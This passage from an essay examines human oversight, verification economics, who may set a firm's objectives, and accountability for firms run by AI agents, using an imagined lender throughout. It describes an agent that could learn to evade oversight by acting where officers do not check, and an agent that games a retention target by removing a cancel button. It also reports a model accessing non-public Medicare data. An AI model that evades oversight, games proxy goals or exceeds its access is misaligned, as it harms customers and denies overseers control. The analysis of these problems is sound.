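A loan officer who reads the credit agent's verdict before opening the file may adopt the agent's view. She then tends to miss the agent's errors, and much of the benefit of using a person is lost. A firm can try to prevent this by having her decide first. Ghanem cites Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that people relied less on wrong AI answers when the design made them think for themselves, for example by having them commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's.

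When the officer judges a file first, she does the whole task herself and the lender saves no labor on it. Judging first also may not be enough to catch the AI's errors. The reviewers in Dong and colleagues' experiment had already scored every video alone when they saw the AI's scores, and still caught fewer than half of the planted errors. They rarely changed their own scores, though, so forming a view first may have protected their judgment more than it helped them notice the AI's mistakes.

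Ghanem also recommends planting errors in the work the reviewer checks and giving her regular practice without the AI. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts' vigilance recovered when the automation's reliability varied, which is some reason to think planted errors would help.

Practice matters because reviewing may erode the skill it requires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this happens to people who supervise AI agents. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. Experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Someone who starts work after the agents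 arrive may never acquire the skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could teach a system to produce more of what careless reviewers approve, because developers often train models on human feedback. They recommend pausing at important decisions, rotating reviewers, and using routines that preserve expertise.

The position paper takes much of its evidence from older kinds of automation and from self-reports. Its claim that supervising agents weakens supervisors over the years is plausible, but the paper does not measure this effect. A firm could measure it by testing the same reviewers with planted errors every six months.

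In 2022, the technology policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it. This is a sensible standard for a private lender too. The lender would have to test its loan officers as it tests the compliance agent, and it might find that some of them added nothing to the check.

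The evidence on reviewers therefore supports using people as checkers where their mistakes differ enough from the machines' to justify the cost, but it doesn't support a general rule that the checker must be human.

### The economics of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider what happens when that cost becomes the main constraint. In their model, cheaper computing keeps reducing the cost of having an AI do a task, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Firms can then produce far more than they can afford to check. The dangerous tasks are those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because a firm that automates them anyway keeps the profit while other people bear some of the risk.

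Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn judgment through routine work, so a lender that automates this work may have nobody to replace its senior underwriters when they retire. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". The "Codifier's Curse" affects senior staff. Each time an underwriter overrules the credit agent and explains why, she creates a training example for the system that may replace her.

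These theoretical predictions assume that verification is mostly human work. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI checkers share blind spots with the systems they check, which gives firms false confidence. The evidence on correlated errors partly supports them. But Litvak's pooled reviewers caught 93 of 100 planted errors, and a program that enforces a rate cap costs almost nothing to run. If machines can do much of the checking, its cost will fall too, and the shortage of human time will matter mainly for catching errors that machines share.

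Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, consider the individual employee. Their formal model shows that someone with no bias at all may still check too little. Let d be the share of tasks she gives to the AI, and s the effort she puts into checking its work. She gets a task right by herself with probability p_w, the AI does so with probability p_a, and her checking detects an AI error with probability φ(s). The chance that a task ends up right is

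P(success) = (1 − d)p_w + d p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w.

The last term covers the tasks that the AI gets wrong and the employee notices and redoes correctly. For any given level of checking, her payoff is linear in d, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing.

In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, an officer is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. She gains 8 from a right decision and loses 6 from a wrong one. If she does the work herself, her expected payoff is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 4.5, before subtracting for her effort. If she passes on the AI's decisions unread, it is 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, with no effort. If she is so poor at spotting AI errors that checking is not worthwhile for her, she will do the work herself when the effort lowers her payoff by less than 1.4, and otherwise leave all of it to the AI.

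Two such officers with costs of 1.3 and 1.5 would have looked almost identical before the AI arrived. Afterwards, the officer with the lower cost reads every file, while the other reads none. The firm has more at stake than she does, gaining 14 from a right decision and losing 12 from a wrong one, so her value to it falls from about 7 to 4.9. Doubling her loss from a wrong decision to 12 would raise the switching point from 1.4 to 2. But Huang and colleagues show that changing incentives can leave the firm worse off.

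Their theorem shows that checking can drop suddenly even without laziness or bias. These illustrative numbers cannot show how often this happens.

Han predicts that as AI systems become more capable, the autonomy a firm gives them will level off at the firm's capacity to verify their decisions, and at a lower level where the stakes are higher. By verification Han means explaining and reconstructing a decision afterwards, not catching an error beforehand. In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to turn a refusal into an approval. An auditor with only the new model could not have reproduced the original refusal.

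Han offers the leveling-off as a proposition for others to test. The paper's four studies mainly measure whether decisions can be reproduced, and none tracks how much authority firms delegate over time.

Catalini and colleagues would expect many firms to keep delegating past the point where Han thinks they will stop. Which prediction is right probably depends on who bears the consequences when a firm cannot justify a decision. A bank that expects an examiner to ask about a refusal six months later has a reason to limit delegation, while a firm that nobody examines may find it cheaper to delegate and handle complaints as they arrive.

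### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

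For most systems, this requires much less than a human decision on every case. A lender might comply by having an officer who monitors the credit agent and can intervene, if that is effective oversight for the risk involved. For some biometric identification, however, the Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The imagined lender would be covered if it operated in the EU, because the Act classifies systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported in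 July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force.

When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the technical standard for human oversight was still a draft and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, may lead an agent to evade oversight. An officer who meets every description in Article 14 could then be overseeing an agent that has learned which of its actions she does not check.

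Ghanem points out that a simple program outside the AI system could trigger an emergency stop faster than a person could, provided that somebody chose its thresholds and took responsibility for them. Article 14 of the Act still requires that a person be able to intervene, which is more than the argument from independence supports.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink objects that the human overseer may take the blame for failures that nobody in that role could have prevented. If the lender's officer oversees 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, she has less than three seconds for each. If the credit agent turns out to have been unlawfully refusing self-employed applicants, the lender can truthfully say that a trained person was watching and had the power to stop it. But she could have seen the pattern only in monthly totals, which nobody gave her.

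The Act does not assign the blame this way. Article 14 sets requirements for the system's design, and Article 26 requires the firm using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Fink's objection is strongest where a firm complies on paper, giving the officer a title and a stop button but too little time or information to use them. Planted errors would help to identify such cases. If several capable officers with the same workload and information all miss the same kind of error, the fault lies in how the lender designed the job, and replacing the officer will not fix it.

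## Who may set the firm's objectives

A person or program that checks work needs a standard to check it against. If the lender's board has decided to lend more to small businesses and accept lower profits for three years, an auditor can check whether the agents are doing that. The auditor could not show in the same way that the board should have decided differently, because another board could have chosen higher profits without making any mistake. The argument from standing concerns who is entitled to make such choices, and it would apply even if the lender's agents never misread a file.

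### The constitutive argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An automated firm's agents need an objective, and the facts about the firm and its market usually leave several open.
2. One of these becomes the firm's objective because a party entitled to choose has adopted it, either directly or through authorized representatives.
3. Predicting that a party would adopt an objective is different from that party adopting it.
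4. An AI system has no entitlement of its own to choose the firm's objective, and does not gain one by predicting or managing well.
5. So a system may propose an objective, or forecast which one the owners would choose, but the objective is the firm's only if the owners or their authorized representatives adopt it.

Premise 3 is the easiest to accept. A man may know for certain that his wife will take a job offer, but he cannot accept it for her just by knowing this. Premise 4 describes present institutions, which a legislature could change, as the proposals for ownerless companies show. Most objections are to premise 2, because a firm might get its objective from law, market pressure or internal bargaining without anyone choosing it.

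The conclusion is compatible with a lot of automation. A shareholder could in principle make a system her proxy, as long as she could revoke the permission.

### Where the owners' standing comes from

Owners have standing to set the firm's objectives partly because contracts have gaps. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) start from the cost of writing a contract that covers every situation. In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a set number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract does not mention another run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to do it. Grossman and Hart call this power a residual right of control and define ownership by it. In a corporation, the shareholders hold this right as a group and delegate it to the board, which also has a statutory power to manage.

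If a lender rents its pricing agent under a contract that doesn't cover updates, the vendor decides when to replace the model, and the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. A board that wanted to keep control of the lender's objectives would have to negotiate a right to test or refuse updates.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines the owner's power more narrowly, as the ability to exclude others from using an asset, and separates it from the right to the profits. For example, a pension fund could buy a tenth of the lender's profits by contract without gaining any say in what the lender does.

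Both papers are about efficiency. In one of Hart and Moore's examples, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on a yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef, skipper and tycoon split the 240 three ways. The chef gets 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns it, the chef splits the 240 only with him and gets 120, so he learns it. Ownership should therefore go where it encourages useful investment. This explains why it matters who has residual control, but it does not show that the owner must be human or that the owner's goals are good.

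Ghanem calls the corresponding power over software "specification authority", meaning the entitlement to decide what a system ought to do. Only the party that the system is for can settle whether a requirement is right, even if that party is a poor judge. A model might detect before the board does that the lender's credit policy leaves out a type of debt, and might draft a better correction than the board would, but the correction would take effect only if the board adopted it.

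Li and colleagues distinguish between clarifying a goal and revising it. An agent that asks what the board meant by "small business" is gathering information it might also find in old minutes. If the agent concludes that the lender should stop serving small businesses, it needs the principal's authority to act on that conclusion, and that authority comes from rules that institutions have adopted. They leave it to society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate, and their claim covers only AI systems that serve human purposes. Like Ghanem, they assume that the system works for some person or institution, so neither account proves that an AI system could never be given the authority to set goals.

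### Profit as the default

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) quotes a 1970 essay in which the economist Milton Friedman says that an executive must run the business according to its owners' desires. He thought these would "generally" be to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. The essay is often cited by people who think nobody has to choose a company's objectives, because law and market pressure already commit it to making as much money as it lawfully can. But Friedman based this default on an estimate of what owners want, and the estimate could be wrong for a particular company.

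Hart and Zingales argue that Friedman is often wrong to say a company should earn money and let its shareholders spend it on good causes. They ask why a woman who would spend $100 to reduce pollution damage by $120 would not want a company she partly owns to do the same. They accept Friedman's view for charitable donations, which shareholders can make themselves, but reject it where the harm is part of how the company makes its money. If Walmart's shareholders worry about mass shootings, it may be cheaper for Walmart to stop selling high-capacity magazines than for the shareholders to spend the profits on gun control.

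The law limits the objectives owners may choose. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defense at craigslist, the classified-advertising company. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders said they had adopted the defense to protect the company's community-minded culture. The court held that directors of a for-profit corporation must promote its value for the benefit of its stockholders, who included eBay. Hart and Zingales consider shareholder value an economically weak criterion, but they acknowledge in *The New Corporate Governance* that courts have sustained it.

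Even this rule leaves a board with many choices. As Hart and Zingales point out, courts rarely overrule a board unless it enriches itself or openly says that it is not maximizing value. Martin Shkreli, who ran the drug company Turing, reportedly said that his duty to shareholders obliged him to keep a fifty-fold price increase. Hart and Zingales reply that he could safely have refused to raise the price on the grounds that the increase would damage the company's reputation.

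The default also varies between countries. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares four models of corporate purpose in common-law statutes, ranging from shareholder primacy to stakeholder value. It finds that the codes in the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and India give directors ways to take a broader view of the company's purpose, which matters when a board decides whether to replace employees with AI. Legislatures chose these defaults, and founders choose which kind of company to set up. But owners who accept the default may do little more to set the objective than sign the incorporation papers.

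Markets can lead a company to an objective its owners would have voted against. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share under the policy most shareholders favor, and $150 under a more harmful one. A bidder offers $120 for every share and announces that, if it wins a majority, it will buy out the remaining shareholders at $110. A small shareholder can assume her decision will not affect the result. If the bid succeeds, she gets $120 by selling and $110 by holding out. If it fails, she can sell at $120 and buy back at $100. So she and the other shareholders sell, and the bidder adopts the harmful policy. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They add that US court decisions and takeover defenses now largely prevent such bids.

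### A forecast in place of a vote

Suppose the lender's board buys a system that has correctly forecast 99 of the last 100 shareholder votes. The board proposes to stop holding the votes and act on the forecasts instead.

The forecaster's 99% accuracy may be a poor measure of how well it predicts the most important votes, those in which shareholders reject the board's recommendation. If shareholders followed the recommendation in 95 of the 100 votes, a system that always predicted this would have been right 95% of the time. The forecaster's one mistake may have been among the other five votes, in which case it would have predicted only four of the five correctly. The board would also need real votes to measure the system's accuracy, which could decline as shares changed hands.

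One could object that a vote is itself only evidence of what shareholders want, so preferences inferred from other behavior might serve as well. Hart and Zingales' model gives a reason for doubt. One policy earns $100 and does no harm, while another earns $150 and causes $60 worth of pollution. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a shareholder gives to the harm. She votes for the clean policy if

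100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means that λ must be greater than 5/6. But in the model she takes the harm into account only if she feels responsible for the decision, as she does when she votes as though her vote will decide the outcome. The same woman will pay full price for shares in a company that has already chosen to pollute. A system that inferred her preferences from her trades would conclude that she wanted the $150.

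The evidence for this assumption is indirect. In one study that Hart and Zingales cite, 10% to 25% of households did not answer the door when warned that a fundraiser might visit, which suggests that people avoid having to make such decisions. If the assumption is right, the system would have to learn from the votes that the board is proposing to stop holding.

Sometimes the shareholders as a group have no preference to infer. Suppose three equal blocs rank the lender's possible priorities as follows.

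| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' families | Growth | Dividends | Cheaper loans |
| Pension funds | Dividends | Cheaper loans | Growth |
| Customers who own shares | Cheaper loans | Growth | Dividends |

When three blocs of shareholders vote on objectives in pairs, growth can beat dividends by two blocs to one, dividends can beat cheaper loans, and cheaper loans can beat growth. A system could forecast all three votes correctly and still not find an objective that a majority prefers to each of the others, because none exists. The winner depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda has power over the result. Hart and Zingales concede that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, maximizing market value may be the best available compromise.

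Even if the system is never wrong and shareholders always have a clear preference, a shareholder who opposes a merger may reasonably ask for a vote when the board tells her that a model predicted she would lose. If she loses a vote, she can see that most of the shares were against her. With only a prediction, she has to trust the board's choice of model and data. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* notes that a shareholder vote eases Friedman's concern about self-interested managers, because managers then do not choose a social objective on their own. A board that controlled the model would weaken this protection.

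Shareholders could recover most of what they had lost by voting once to let the system act for them, as long as they could withdraw that permission. They might also let holders of 5% of the shares demand a real vote. Hart and Zingales suggest the same threshold for putting proposals on the ballot. This arrangement would satisfy the constitutive argument, even though shareholders would seldom vote.

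A good forecast could follow the wishes of a fund's investors more closely than the fund manager's guess does now, provided that the investors had agreed to its use. When Hart and Zingales wrote, institutional investors owned 60% of US public equity, and most of the institutions that pressed companies on environmental and social matters set the goals without surveying the people whose money they managed.

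### A goal fixed once in a charter

The founders might instead choose the lender's objective once, write it into the charter and withdraw. Hart and Zingales consider a complete charter of this kind "probably infeasible". The right policy and the future circumstances it depends on are both hard to describe. Courts might also refuse to uphold an unalterable charter if enough later shareholders wanted to change it. A general mission statement is easier to write, but shareholders would struggle to enforce it because courts defer to boards.

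Founders could state their purpose in a page and leave a capable AI agent to work out what it requires in situations they never imagined. This seems to remove the difficulty of writing the charter, but it gives the agent much of the power to set the firm's objective. In Grossman and Hart's terms, whoever decides what the document leaves open has residual control. For example, if a lender's charter promises "fair credit for working families", and most of its customers later earn their living by renting out AI agents, somebody has to decide whether those customers count as working families.

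Founders can sometimes preserve a purpose after they are gone. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, holds a large block of shares in the brewer Carlsberg, and the founder of such a foundation can pick its first board. Hart and Zingales think charitable foundations generally stay true to their founders' wishes, though they name the Ford Foundation as an exception. These arrangements keep people in place who can interpret the purpose and choose their own successors. Catalini and colleagues reach a similar view from their economic model, in which AI agents need continuing maintenance to stay aligned with human intentions, and a one-time specification is not enough.

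### Goals that emerge from bargaining

Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a firm is a coalition of groups with conflicting aims, and its goals emerge from bargaining between them. At a lender run by people, for example, the sales department wants more loans and the risk department wants safer ones, and the lending target may be a compromise that nobody at the top designed. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* quotes the legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout, who similarly describe directors as "mediating hierarchs" whose task is to balance competing interests so that the coalition stays together.

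This probably describes most firms better than a board handing down a goal does. It is consistent with premise 2, which is about what gives a goal its authority, wherever the goal came from. The compromise binds the lender's staff because the board has accepted it, or at least left it in place when it could have changed it. If the sales and risk departments agreed to ignore the board's limit on bad loans, their agreement would not become the lender's objective.

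Automation may also remove some of the bargaining. A complaints manager who thinks a new fee is unfair can argue with the sales department, delay the launch or resign. If AI agents handle both complaints and sales and pursue the same instruction from the board, the fee may go unchallenged, and any mistake in the instruction's wording is more likely to affect customers.

### When interpreting a goal partly sets it

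The hardest cases for the constitutive argument arise after the board has adopted a goal. Suppose the lender sells an account with a credit line for $15 a month, and 1,000 customers cancel each month. The board tells an agent to "improve customer retention". The agent estimates that answering complaints within an hour would prevent 100 cancellations a month. Removing the cancel button and making customers phone to cancel would prevent 300 and cost less. Assume both options are lawful and the agent chooses to remove the button.

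Whether this was a mistake depends on what the board wanted. If it wanted customers who were happy to stay, retention was only a proxy, and the agent produced what Catalini and colleagues call "counterfeit utility", output that satisfies the measure but violates the intention behind it. If it wanted the $15 a month, the agent did its job. But the directors may never have thought about the difference. In that case they had no intention on this point for the agent to follow, and the agent set part of the lender's objective when it chose for them.

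Li and colleagues' distinction between clarifying and revising is hard to apply here. When the agent asks the directors what they meant, they may form a new intention but answer as though they were reporting an old one. The lender could get some idea of which happened by asking each director separately before they discuss the question. The agent was probably missing information if they all give the same answer, but the board still has a choice to make if they split.

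Managers have always interpreted vague instructions, and boards have accepted the results. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that delegation to people works because a subordinate has absorbed the organization's unwritten expectations and can be corrected in conversation, and that a firm can't rely on either with an AI agent. This may underestimate how many of these expectations language models have learned from their training data, which includes many complaints about subscriptions that are hard to cancel. However, an agent can apply its interpretation to every customer overnight, while a manager would need the cooperation of colleagues who might object.

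### Ratification, escalation and periodic review

Baum and colleagues propose that the principal write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda states the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand the decision to a person. The principal inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The agenda need not cover everything, because she is supposed to discover through inspection what she left out, including choices she had never made.

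The simplest safeguard is ratification, in which the agent reports how it proposes to interpret the goal and the board approves or rejects the proposal. At the lender, the directors would have to see both options and who would be worse off under each. If they learned only that cancellations had fallen by 30%, they would probably approve without understanding the decision. The agent also selects the options, so a board that only chooses between two of its proposals may be adopting objectives that it did little to shape.

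A board cannot ratify every interpretation, so it needs rules about which ones to escalate. Baum and colleagues suggest triggers such as uncertainty, novelty, high stakes and signs of drift. The uncertainty trigger would not have helped in the retention case if the agent had been confident that removing the button was the best way to improve retention. A rule tied to something observable would work better, such as requiring approval for any change that makes it harder for a customer to leave, but someone has to anticipate the problem to write such a rule.

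Ghanem's "action envelope" is similar: an accountable person authorizes a class of actions in advance, and the agent may then take them without asking. Ghanem requires these actions to be reversible on a timescale the organization can tolerate. This test suits the security systems Ghanem has in mind, but it would be too weak for the lender if it ignored the effects on customers. The lender can restore the cancel button in a minute, but customers who gave up trying to cancel by phone have already paid for another month.

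Periodic review can catch problems that the triggers miss, especially when each decision looks reasonable by itself. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's calendar. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students who want supervision, because they often ask at short notice. She would object to the pattern, though not to any single refusal. The lender's directors might miss a similar problem when they read individual cases but notice it in a monthly table of cancellations, complaints and fees.

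Li and colleagues give a formula for how far apart checks can be. If each step of the agent's work is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were correct, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. To keep this guarantee at or above a target τ (tau), the longest interval between checks is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With p at 0.95 and a target of 0.5, the board could wait 13 steps. If it raised the target to 0.9, it could wait only two.

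It is hard to estimate p for interpretations of a goal because a "correct" interpretation is one the board would endorse. The board could review a random sample and count how many it overturned, though a board that tends to approve whatever is profitable would overturn too few. The board would also need to decide which errors are serious enough to count.

Suppose the lender's agents make 400 such interpretations in a quarter. Ten trigger escalation and the board samples another 20, so the remaining 370 stand without review. The board has authorized them in the sense that it gave the agents room to interpret and can reverse any it later discovers. That satisfies the constitutive argument, but the agents have chosen much of what the lender actually pursues.

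How much this matters depends on what the 370 contain. Baum and colleagues argue that a firm should postpone deploying a high-risk agent if it cannot make the agent's conduct open to inspection and its agenda easy to revise. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not settle whether current systems can meet these conditions. A lender could reasonably apply the standard to cancellation terms and fees and let the agent word its reminder emails.

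## What accountability consists of and who can bear it

Removing the cancel button might have been one of the 370 interpretations that the lender's board never reviewed. If several hundred customers then paid for months they did not want, they would ask who will explain the decision and who will refund their money.

### An actor and a forum

The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor, which has to explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can question and judge it. The forum could be a court, a regulator, a superior or a journalist. In this sense, the lender's directors are accountable to its shareholders, and the lender is accountable to its regulator.

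The actor must also face possible consequences; otherwise it is only volunteering information. The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman often can't punish an agency but can expose it, which leads parliament to put pressure on the minister. Transparency alone is not enough, because the lender could post all of its agents' logs online without any particular body questioning it.

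The actor can be an organization as well as a person. Outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to an organization's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the whole organization, its top official, any one member for all of the organization's conduct, or each person in proportion to what he or she did. Bovens considers the proportionate approach the fairest way to assign blame. But if the agent at an automated lender made the choice that mattered, each person's contribution could be too small to deserve serious blame, and only the company or its chief executive would be left to hold to account.

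Bovens wrote about public bodies, especially those of the European Union, but his definition also works for firms. It covers explanation in detail but doesn't specify the consequences. For an automated firm, it helps to ask separately whether the consequences compensate the people harmed, deter the firm from repeating the harm, and place blame on someone who deserves it.

### Explaining

An AI system can do much of the explaining. The lender's agent could list the options it considered and how many cancellations it expected under each, and its log may be more accurate than a manager's memory. But a regulator would also want to know why the lender let an agent change its cancellation terms, and why nobody noticed the complaints.

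An honest person can still fail to answer such questions. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a hypothetical public employee who uses software to rank job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it for every post, but they give her little time and poor training. When a rejected applicant asks for a reason, she truthfully says that the ranking seemed the fairest and most accurate method she had. But the software was unsuited to that post, so her reason doesn't justify the decision. The applicant may also be entitled to an answer from her but not from her boss or the software's developer, who made the more important choices. A lender that names a human to explain its decisions will therefore achieve little if she doesn't understand the agents, or if the regulator can't question the people above her.

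OpenAI had to explain itself to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 after one of its unreleased models accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on June 18. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August but did not notify the government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly available address. OpenAI said the model had accessed no personal health records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew from the United States to the hearing in Sydney and began with an apology. Sam Altman, who heads the company, declined to appear.

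Kwon had to answer for the company's delay as well as the model's behavior. A perfect record of the model's actions on June 18 could not have explained why the company then took weeks to tell anyone. He told the hearing that the response had not been good enough, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports an admission that the company's initial responses "fell short".

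The consequences at that point were mostly reputational. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and would monitor the training of new models more closely. The government had set up a task force and was considering further regulation. This meets Bovens's definition of accountability, because the inquiry could ask questions and worse consequences might follow. But when publicity is the main sanction, it matters who appears. The Straits Times points out that Altman would have attracted more coverage than Kwon did. An AI system sent to answer the same questions might have been better informed than either man, but it would have had no career or reputation of its own at risk.

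### Compensating

Compensation requires money and a rule about who has to pay it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal case that Li and colleagues summarize, the airline disputed that it had to pay. Its chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, but the airline did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable.

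If Air Canada had won on that point, the passenger would have been left with a claim against software that owned nothing. Instead, the company was held responsible and had to pay. That outcome didn't depend on how good the chatbot was, or on finding an employee who had misunderstood the fare rules.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe several ways in which US law might make someone pay for an AI agent's mistake:

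- Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. This does not ordinarily cover independent contractors.
- A principal may also be liable for its own carelessness in selecting or supervising an agent. The lender might be liable for negligent selection if it bought the credit agent without testing it, and for negligent supervision if that agent then passed work to an unreliable one.
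- Product liability can reach the agent's developer and others in the supply chain, usually without proof that they were careless.

Software resembles both a product and a service, so it is not settled which of these rules fits it best. Some scholars favor making developers pay because customers often can't detect or fix a defect. Developers may resist because they can't foresee everything their customers will do with an agent. Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and customers divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable by default.

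Under all of these rules, a person or a company ends up paying, partly because AI systems generally cannot own property. English law, for example, does not recognize an AI system as a legal person, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. A legislature could change this, and a customer who is owed $15 would be just as well off if the money came from an account that an AI system controlled. Compensation therefore requires a party with assets, but that party does not have to be human.

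### Being deterred

A human chief executive has reason to fear both bankruptcy and prison, while an AI system in the same position could face only something like bankruptcy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made this argument in response to the Argentine proposal for companies without people, according to Trowers & Hamlins.

A company cannot go to prison, which weakens the argument. The legal scholar John Coffee examined this problem in his 1981 article *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick*. A fine can take only what a company has, which is too little to deter some offenses. Prosecutors can still charge the executives, but automation makes this harder if no executive took part in the decision.

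A profit-maximizing agent can respond to penalties without fear. If removing the cancel button would earn the lender $50,000 and bring an expected fine of $80,000, an agent that counts the fine as a cost will keep the button. It may do so more reliably than a manager who assumes he won't get caught. But the agent will respond only to costs it counts, and a company can't lose more money than it has.

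The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this limit in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm this year. The company has $5 million in assets, and a precaution costing $400,000 would remove the risk entirely. The expected harm is

0.02 × $50 million = $1 million,

so the precaution is clearly worth its cost to society. But the company cannot lose more than its $5 million, so its expected liability is only

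0.02 × $5 million = $100,000.

It saves $300,000 on average by skipping the precaution. A more capable agent would not help, since it would do the same calculation and perhaps follow it more strictly.

The company would break even on the precaution if it stood to lose $20 million, because 2% of $20 million is $400,000. A regulator could put that much at stake by requiring a bond, which is money deposited in advance and forfeited if the harm occurs. Investors would have to add at least $15 million to the company's own $5 million, and victims of a $50 million accident would still be $30 million short. A $45 million bond would cover them in full, but if the investors could have earned three percentage points more elsewhere, it would cost them $1.35 million a year, which is more than the expected harm. They might then close a company that could have operated safely by spending another $400,000.

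Compulsory insurance ties up less money. Suppose the law requires $50 million of cover. If we ignore the insurer's overheads, the premium would be about $1 million without the precaution and close to zero with it, so the company would take the precaution. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken it. Otherwise, the insurer will charge $1 million either way, and the company will save $400,000 by doing nothing.

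| Arrangement | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Does the company take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own $5 million only | $100,000 | $400,000 | No |
| $15 million bond added | $400,000 | $400,000 | Indifferent |
| $45 million bond added | $1 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| Insurance, precaution visible to insurer | $1 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| Insurance, precaution hidden from insurer | $1 million | $1.4 million | No |

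The bond figures leave out the cost of tying up the money.

Insurers often deal with hidden carelessness by making the customer pay the first part of any loss. That would not work here, because the company would have to pay the first $20 million and has only $5 million. The company also would not buy full cover voluntarily, because it would be spending at least $400,000 to remove an expected loss of $100,000.

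Much therefore depends on whether insurers can assess AI agents. They could require the tests with planted errors described earlier, but they would also have to account for many customers using the same model. If an insurer covers a hundred lenders that use one model, a flaw in it might lead to a hundred claims in the same month.

Bonds and insurance can provide much of the deterrence without a human defendant. The threat of prison adds the most deterrence where the possible harm is larger than anyone will insure, and then only if the person threatened could have prevented that harm.

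### The responsibility gap

Blame is harder to assign. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that we can justly hold someone responsible only if she had control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, it is usually simple to decide who is responsible. The operator is responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

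A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case well. Matthias describes an office elevator that adjusts itself to the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the elevator had altered its own settings after installation. The manufacturer also can't remove such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face cases in which it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

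Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. A customer can get a refund even if nobody deserves blame, and Matthias notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

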